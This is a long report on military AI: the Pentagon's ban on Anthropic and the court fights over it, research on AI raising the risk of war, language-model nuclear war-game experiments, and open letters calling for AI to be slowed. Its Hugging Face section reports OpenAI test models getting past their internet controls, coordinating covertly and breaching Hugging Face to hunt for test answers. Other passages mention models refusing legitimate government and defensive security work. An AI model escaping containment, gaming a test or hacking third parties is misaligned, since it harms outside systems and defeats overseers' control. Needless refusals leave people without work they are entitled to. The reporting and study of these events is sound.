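Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

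Within days the Treasury was removing Claude from its systems, the Department of Homeland Security was blocking it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had prohibited its use. Hegseth signed formal designations on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, and the government appealed, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company"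 against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had dropped its central technical argument, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

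Lin's court held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. It also held that the designation didn't fit the law Hegseth had cited, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier, but found that the government had gone further and illegally punished Anthropic.

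A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The second designation was still in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it 2–1 on September 25.

The second law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might do this to stop Claude from performing national security work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can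 label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, even though Anthropic later fixed the problems. The incident the government kept raising in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the version built for national security.

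Henderson has the better argument about what "manipulate" should cover. Developers train nearly every commercial model to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. If motive is irrelevant, that training is manipulation too. A defence secretary would still have to find that the training threatened national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the ruling gives the secretary a lot of room to decide both. The majority's worry still has some basis, because an army that plans around a tool needs to know that the next version will do the same job.

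On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work.

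### Objections from both sides

Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" has a serious argument behind it. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, argued in a court brief that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that a supplier that can withhold or set conditions on access to critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

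This is a good argument against letting a supplier approve operations one by one, but a weaker one against a supplier that states its limits in advance and lets the customer go elsewhere. Elected government also includes Congress, which could make a company's own rules much less important by passing a law on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Until it does, "any lawful use" leaves most of the decision to the Pentagon.

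Other critics think Anthropic refused far too little. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi supports export controls but objects to the adversarial tone of Amodei's essay and to what he sees as a commitment to race because others will race anyway. On this view, a company that supplies intelligence and cyber tools to one side gives the other side a reason to hurry, then cites that side's progress as a reason to continue. Amodei answers that only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI. That may be true, but a Chinese developer could justify working for the Chinese military in the same way.

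This objection also applies to domestic uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Anthropic supplies Claude to classified networks through partners including Palantir, whose software American immigration authorities use to track down migrants. Anthropic's two rules are loose enough to allow this arrangement.

### Whether refusal changes what a military gets

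Maven continued with another supplier after Google withdrew. Google later returned to military work, and its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when the platform opened in December 2025. The Pentagon also replaced Anthropic, with OpenAI announcing an agreement within hours of the ban. Tom's Hardware reported that the agreement covered the military's classified network. OpenAI and the Pentagon said the arrangement included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff.

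Work on autonomous weapons continued too. SpaceX is competing in a secret Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to DroneXL (2026). Nobody has shown that the Pentagon had planned to put Claude in charge of such weapons, so Anthropic's refusal may not have deprived the military of anything it was about to use.

Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, is the best evidence that a company's refusal can disadvantage a military. In April, weeks after declaring Anthropic a security risk, the government was discussing how to work with it on Mythos, and news reports cited by the California court indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model. Other suppliers evidently couldn't offer a good enough substitute. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes how 17 former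 officials, who had served under both parties, used competition with China as an argument in Anthropic's favour. They said in October that excluding the company could limit the government's access to advanced AI.

A company's bargaining power depends on having something its competitors lack, and it lasts only until they catch up. That gives even a cautious company a reason to stay at the frontier, which works against the hope that refusals will slow AI down. If all the leading companies shared a limit, the Pentagon would find it much harder to avoid that limit by switching suppliers. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic, but they signed it in their personal capacities.

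## The case that military AI makes war more likely

A company's refusal to let its model be used in weapons does little to reduce governments' fear of one another, and some researchers think AI could turn that fear into a war nobody wants. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers in an American race with China to build superintelligence: the other side could win, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of the AI. They say AI could make war more likely by speeding up decisions, making the balance of power harder to judge, making states afraid of being overtaken, and threatening nuclear forces.

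Limits on how armed forces use AI could slow military decisions down again, but would do much less about the fear of being overtaken.

### Decisions too fast for leaders

Suppose two navies with automated weapons face each other in a crisis. One side's software misidentifies a passing drone as an attack and fires. The other side's software detects the shot and fires at the ship it came from. Both sides then launch more drones. By the time either president learns of the fighting, hundreds of sailors are dead and backing down looks like defeat.

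Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, calls this a "flash war" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The name comes from the 2010 "flash crash", when share prices plunged within minutes. It could happen even with people nominally in charge, because an officer with 30 seconds to approve a recommendation and no independent way to check it will probably approve it. Brundage adds that hotlines between governments may be too slow to help.

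Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power will do the same. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders, and a weaker state that is losing ground may want something similar. Rendall and colleagues also worry that leaders will rely too heavily on AI that an enemy can manipulate. Horowitz (2026) thinks people may trust AI less blindly as they gain experience with it. That is plausible for routine work, but hardly anyone gets much experience of nuclear crises.

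A flash war requires both sides to automate retaliation as well as defence. Software that only shoots down incoming missiles can make serious mistakes, but it doesn't attack the country that launched them. A rule that allows automatic defence but requires a person to order any counterattack would therefore remove much of the danger, if both sides kept to it.

### A balance of power that is hard to count

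Governments can count missile silos and bombers from satellites, but much of what makes an AI model capable is in its data, code and training methods, which satellites can't see. Rendall and colleagues note that even direct tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and frequently wrong.

Uncertainty of this kind can cause wars. Fighting harms both sides, so if they agreed on who would win, the weaker side would usually do better by conceding something beforehand. If they disagree, both may expect to win and neither will give way. AI makes such disagreements more likely. For example, one government may trust its superior targeting software without knowing that its enemy has already broken into the network the software runs on.

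James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the 2025 collection, thinks cyberattacks could have the opposite effect. If each government suspects the other has got into its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work. Fearon calls this uncertainty a possible "mild force for peace". But it would not restrain a government that wrongly believes its own network is secure.

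Governments can partly measure a rival's AI capability. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity, so governments can roughly estimate how much compute the rival has. They have more trouble finding out what the rival uses that compute for, or whether its researchers have found a way to get more out of the same chips.

### Striking before a rival gets ahead

Some people expect superintelligence to give one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower or dictate terms to all others. They think this is especially likely if AI models start improving themselves so quickly that a lead of a few months grows instead of shrinking. A government that is behind in such a race may conclude that it will only get weaker, and that if it must fight, it should fight now. States have started preventive wars for this reason before.

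Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop it from developing superintelligence. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's AI programme, and because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, it would be extremely dangerous for either to bomb the other's data centres. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees "a great deal of hype" in this area, and cites the idea that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create openings for a disarming strike.

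These doubts are weaker in a crisis. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, even if the rival wasn't close to a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" encourages the belief that AI will be decisive, which is the more dangerous one for leaders to hold.

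War over Taiwan seems more likely than an air raid on an American data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of war between the United States and China. An AI race gives both governments another reason to care who controls the island, which would make any crisis there harder to settle.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

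Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. States protect this ability by hiding submarines at sea and moving missiles on land. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that deterrence is a key check on what technologically powerful states can impose on weaker ones.

AI might weaken this check in several ways. It could combine data from many sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers. It could run a missile defence good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first attack. Or it could break into the command system and block the order to retaliate. These abilities would be more dangerous together, because a missile defence that couldn't stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that were left.

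Fearon replies that a state could counter all of them without having equally advanced AI:

- Against detection, it could use decoys and random movements. Submarines could even hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.
- Against missile defence, it could use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether by smuggling small bombs into the enemy's country.
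- Against hacking, it could cut its nuclear systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and give commanders printed tables of random codes.

The attacker would also have to get thousands of steps right on the first attempt, without having rehearsed the whole operation. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Even a near-perfect strike might not be enough, since destroying 95 percent of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 30. Rodriguez, summarising the interview with Winter-Levy and co-author Nikita Lalwani, calls dominance through a 95 percent effective first strike a "massive, unlikely gamble".

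The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view, and notes that military planners have long considered using nuclear weapons to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. Timing is also a problem for Fearon's argument, because new submarines take years to build. If AI advanced much faster than that, a state could be vulnerable before its countermeasures were ready.

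Some of the countermeasures are frightening in themselves, such as hiding bombs in a rival's cities or programming missiles that can't be contacted after launch. LawAI, a legal research group, expects countries that fear losing their deterrent to turn to high-risk strategies to preserve it. Horowitz argues that the less confident states are in their second strike, the more likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. A threat to nuclear forces could therefore make a flash war more likely, even if a disarming attack would never have worked.

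Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring new dangers. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to shoot. He worries even more about terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction. But he sees no leap in military power that would justify "present-day panic". If he is right, states have less reason to attack a rival's AI programme or to race against it.

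### AI that helps leaders avoid mistakes

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, agrees that uncertainty is dangerous but thinks faster AI development could reduce it. In her essay in the 2025 collection, she argues that the riskiest time is the long period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. During that period, governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She would rather they got through it quickly, while being open enough that each can follow the others' progress.

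Kreps expects AGI to be most useful for forecasting, not for choosing targets. Leaders considering a blockade, for example, could ask AGI how the other side would interpret it, what it would do to the economy and whether allied militias might join in. If rival governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree on which actions were most likely to start a war. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, also accept that AGI could reduce misjudgement and help monitor arms control agreements.

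Better forecasts could prevent some wars, but an aggressive government could also use them to judge how far it can push before anyone fights back. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which a race discourages. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that conceals it. She would address this by building up transparency gradually, through measures such as tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. A government could adopt all of these without speeding up AI development, so they fit a slowdown at least as well as a race.

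Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed. He argues that competition makes developers cut corners, and notes that outside testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. They disagree partly about how long the murky period will last. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, governments have much less time to build the shared forecasts and monitoring that Kreps has in mind.

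### The first crisis simulations

To test how existing AI behaves in a crisis, researchers have also asked large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to make or recommend decisions for governments.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight imaginary nations interacting over 14 days. In each simulation, copies of one model ran all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three scenarios, one starting calmly, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

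Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree. On the researchers' escalation scale, GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26 in the calm scenario, though most of the other increases weren't statistically significant. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2 percent of their actions. A raw version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, used them in about 7 percent, and its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

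The setup encouraged some of this conflict because the researchers gave certain nations the goal of changing the world order. They described the work as a proof of concept.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models played the same war game. The 214 experts were divided into 48 teams, each advising an American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026. In the second half of the game, a new AI weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models played separately, simulating whole teams of advisers, with 80 games for each version of the setup.

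GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. Telling the models to simulate pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the simulated advisers rarely argued. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese ships.

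These results are now mostly of historical interest, because companies have since released several generations of models. But they showed that a model could match experts on many choices without reproducing the disagreements among them.

### The 2026 experiments

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play against each other in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

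| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was, because only Gemini chose all-out war. To imitate accidents, Payne's rules occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

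GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate was zero without a deadline and 75 percent with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. None of the models made a concession, although the rules offered eight kinds, from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. Opponents escalated in response to threats more often than they complied.

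A much larger test in August 2026 found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

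The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect real countries' nuclear policies rather than bias.

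Even the language a model reasons in can affect how often it chooses a nuclear attack. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to make the final move in a board game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate, with 30 runs for each condition. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and the launch rate fell from 93 to 37 percent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

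All three experiments included GPT-5.2. It launched nuclear weapons in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs, recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions, and never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules. Touchent told the model to win and made a nuclear launch a guaranteed, risk-free way to do it, while Jensen and colleagues asked for advice and kept no score. Payne's percentages also count whole games, each of which gave a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. No single figure from these experiments measures how warlike GPT-5.2 is.

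### From a simulated crisis to a real one

Simulations are good at finding a model's faults, but passing a few simulated crises would not prove that a model won't escalate a real one. If a model changes its advice when someone repeats the question or switches language, there is little reason to expect it to be reliable in a real crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions.

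The same experiments are poor evidence about how often AI would cause a war. Real leaders have allies, intelligence services and generals who may object, and they can call the other side. They can also ask for more information, an option that Jensen and colleagues left out. In a small follow-up test, those researchers let models reject the listed answers. On an arms control question, every model that rejected them proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original choice between cooperating and refusing had made the models look less flexible than they were.

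It is also unclear whether people would do better. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested human players under the same conditions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compares six models with business students, notes that systematic comparisons of this kind are still rare. Human players know that nobody will die in a game, so even a good comparison might not show how they would behave in a real crisis.

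Armed forces are more likely to use a language model as an adviser than to let it command, but none of these experiments recorded what a human commander decided after receiving a model's advice. The danger would depend partly on how much time the commander had. GLM, a Chinese model, recommended a nuclear threat in about one in five of its answers about crises. A commander with time to ask again might get different advice and become suspicious, but one with only a minute to decide might act on the first answer.

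## How weapons and state rivalry appear in calls to slow AI

The danger of war is one of the better reasons to slow AI down, but the people who signed the best-known appeals hardly mentioned it. They mostly feared that nobody would be able to control very capable AI. They said more about competition than about war, at first competition between companies and by 2026 also between countries.

### Two appeals from 2023

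On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree quickly. The letter now has 31,810 signatures, and the most prominent signatories listed by the institute include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

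The signatories blamed an "out-of-control race" between AI labs and worried about propaganda, lost jobs, and nonhuman minds that might one day replace people. They didn't mention weapons, China, or any rivalry between governments. They also objected to leaving decisions about AI's risks to "unelected tech leaders". Three years later, Pete Hegseth used nearly the same phrase against Anthropic for the opposite purpose.

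Nine days after the open letter, staff at the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which lists "weaponization" among the harms AI already causes and points to the institute's separate work on arms control for autonomous weapons. It also responds to a question about other countries catching up, saying that a six-month pause is too short for that and that nobody "wins" by building AI that may be uncontrollable.

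No pause followed the letter. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

The second appeal was a single sentence, and its signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on May 30, they called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They cited nuclear war to show how serious the risk was, not as something AI might cause. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities.

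The statement is too short for its omissions to mean much. The organisers wanted a text that many people could sign, because experts can find it hard to voice concern about AI's worst risks, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, did bring up weapons in the press release, arguing that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and so could cooperate on AI.

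### A ban that an admiral could sign

The next big appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, went further than a pause. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on October 22, 2025. The institute later counted more than 134,000 signatories.

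This time the organisers did mention national security, but only in a preamble that also lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and human extinction. They attributed the danger to AI companies that want to build superintelligence within a decade, and did not mention a race between governments.

That is a little surprising given who signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under two presidents, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked at the National Security Council, wrote that developers must not unleash a technology "just as lethal as humanity" until they know it can't escape human control. Most critics of military AI worry instead about how commanders will use it.

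The statement does not call for limits on ordinary military AI, so Mullen could sign it without asking the Navy to give up any drones. Another signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, said he wanted AI tools that "strengthen national security".

### AI that speeds up AI research

Two developments explain why the next appeals came in the summer of 2026. The slower one was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic was producing 80 percent of its code with its own Claude Code tool, and that OpenAI had used a model to cut the cost of running its systems by 20 percent. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models were taking on more of his team's work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments.

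If better models help to build still better ones, progress could become too fast for people to check each new model properly. It is uncertain how close the industry is to that point. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be.

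The change also gave a slowdown a purpose some people thought it had lacked. Amodei did not sign the 2023 pause letter, and in September 2026 he wrote that a pause had made "little sense" then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two, because today's models deceive and cheat, and researchers can study why.

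### The attack on Hugging Face

The second development was an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards and set up controls to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were looking for the answers to the test.

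*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises a technical report that OpenAI later published. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible, though the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Copies of these models, acting on their own as agents, coordinated by using an internal software distribution system as a message board. They found Hugging Face passwords or keys left exposed on the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing systems, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories.

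Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20 and went public on July 21.

Leading American models refused to analyse the attack data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). An American company had used a Chinese competitor's model to defend itself against American AI, which should be uncomfortable for anyone who thinks AI safety is a matter of keeping America ahead.

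The damage was small, and OpenAI said no customer data was affected. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said attackers could carry out such breaches with technology already available outside the frontier labs. If he is right, the incident is better evidence of poor control than of a leap in ability. Amodei was more alarmed by the agents' behaviour, since they attacked targets nobody had assigned them and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

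The attack happened because a company was testing its own product. It involved skills that intelligence services want, but no army or government took part, which probably helps explain why the appeals that followed were about control rather than war.

### Why the July letter asked for tools

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By early August it had 1,324 signatories. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the full text, which doesn't mention Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* traces the letter to Anthropic's June call for a verifiable way to pause. The attack may have persuaded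 people to sign, but it can't be the only reason for the letter.

The signatories asked for the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet, partly because they disagreed about whether it was necessary. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces public comments from seventy of them, copied on the first day. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

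They also had practical reasons. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful competitors, and it cannot check whether they have slowed down too. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, a problem that several signatories raised. Dawn Song of Meta wrote that a method for slowing AI "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis", and that a bad one could do more harm than good.

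Fist and colleagues suggest that governments could pace AI development by first specifying how much automation of AI research is likely to be dangerous. Governments would then give any company that passed that threshold incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Countries that distrust each other would also need technology to check that both were keeping an agreement. Fist and colleagues are not certain, however, that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

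Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded more bluntly to the companies' request, saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." This overlooks that one company stopping wouldn't stop the rest. But it is fair to ask what the companies could do without Washington. thezvi argues that they would benefit from putting more of their resources into safety, even if it slowed them down a little.

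The letter is also weaker evidence about the industry than its famous signatories suggest. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's, according to a count quoted by thezvi that used employee numbers from LinkedIn. But Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies.

### Rivalry between states enters the text

The July letter says that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, whereas the 2023 pause letter blamed only the labs.

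In roughly 20 of the 70 comments, people blame a race or competitive pressure, and those who mention China disagree about what to do. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was a much bigger threat because it would lead people to take "terribly excessive safety risks". Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China, which he said had shown a desire to collaborate. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported pacing but didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept going.

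Almost none of the comments are about armed forces. When signatories mention weapons, they usually mean chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that someone might make with AI's help.

Others still blamed only the companies. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged frontier labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, saying the labs' "breakneck" race had outpaced their safety work.

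Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on September 12, with a plan that starts with outside evaluators and ends with global coordination. He begins by listing the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, which he says a commercial race to the bottom makes worse. He doesn't list armies of drones, which he had described at length in January.

China appears in the essay mainly as a limit on how far to slow down. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as the United States' lead allows. He is partly worried about repression, and wrote in the January essay that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He also thinks democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves, so war enters his argument mainly as a reason not to slow down too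 much.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in one model would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

### Comparing the five appeals

In the table, a rivalry is a "cause" if the text says it makes AI development dangerous, and an "obstacle" if the text says it makes slowing down hard.

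| Appeal | Signatories | Request | Weapons or war | Rivalry between companies | Rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 22, 2023 | 31,810, including Bengio and Musk | Pause training above GPT-4's level for at least six months | Not named | Cause | Neither |
| Extinction statement, May 30, 2023 | AI scientists and heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Nuclear war, as a comparison | Neither | Neither |
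| Superintelligence statement, October 22, 2025 | More than 134,000, including Hinton and Mullen | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | "National security risks", in a list | Opposes a "rush", but doesn't name competition | Neither |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 28, 2026 | 1,324 AI company employees | Develop tools for pacing | Not named | Obstacle | Obstacle |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 12, 2026 | Amodei alone | Slow the growth of capabilities | Cyberattacks and bioterrorism, as misuse | Cause | Obstacle |

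None of these appeals gives military use as its main reason. Only three of the five mention competition, which weakens the idea that they are all about it. Rivalry between states became a concern in these appeals in 2026, in addition to rivalry between companies, and Amodei still blames commercial competition for making AI more dangerous.

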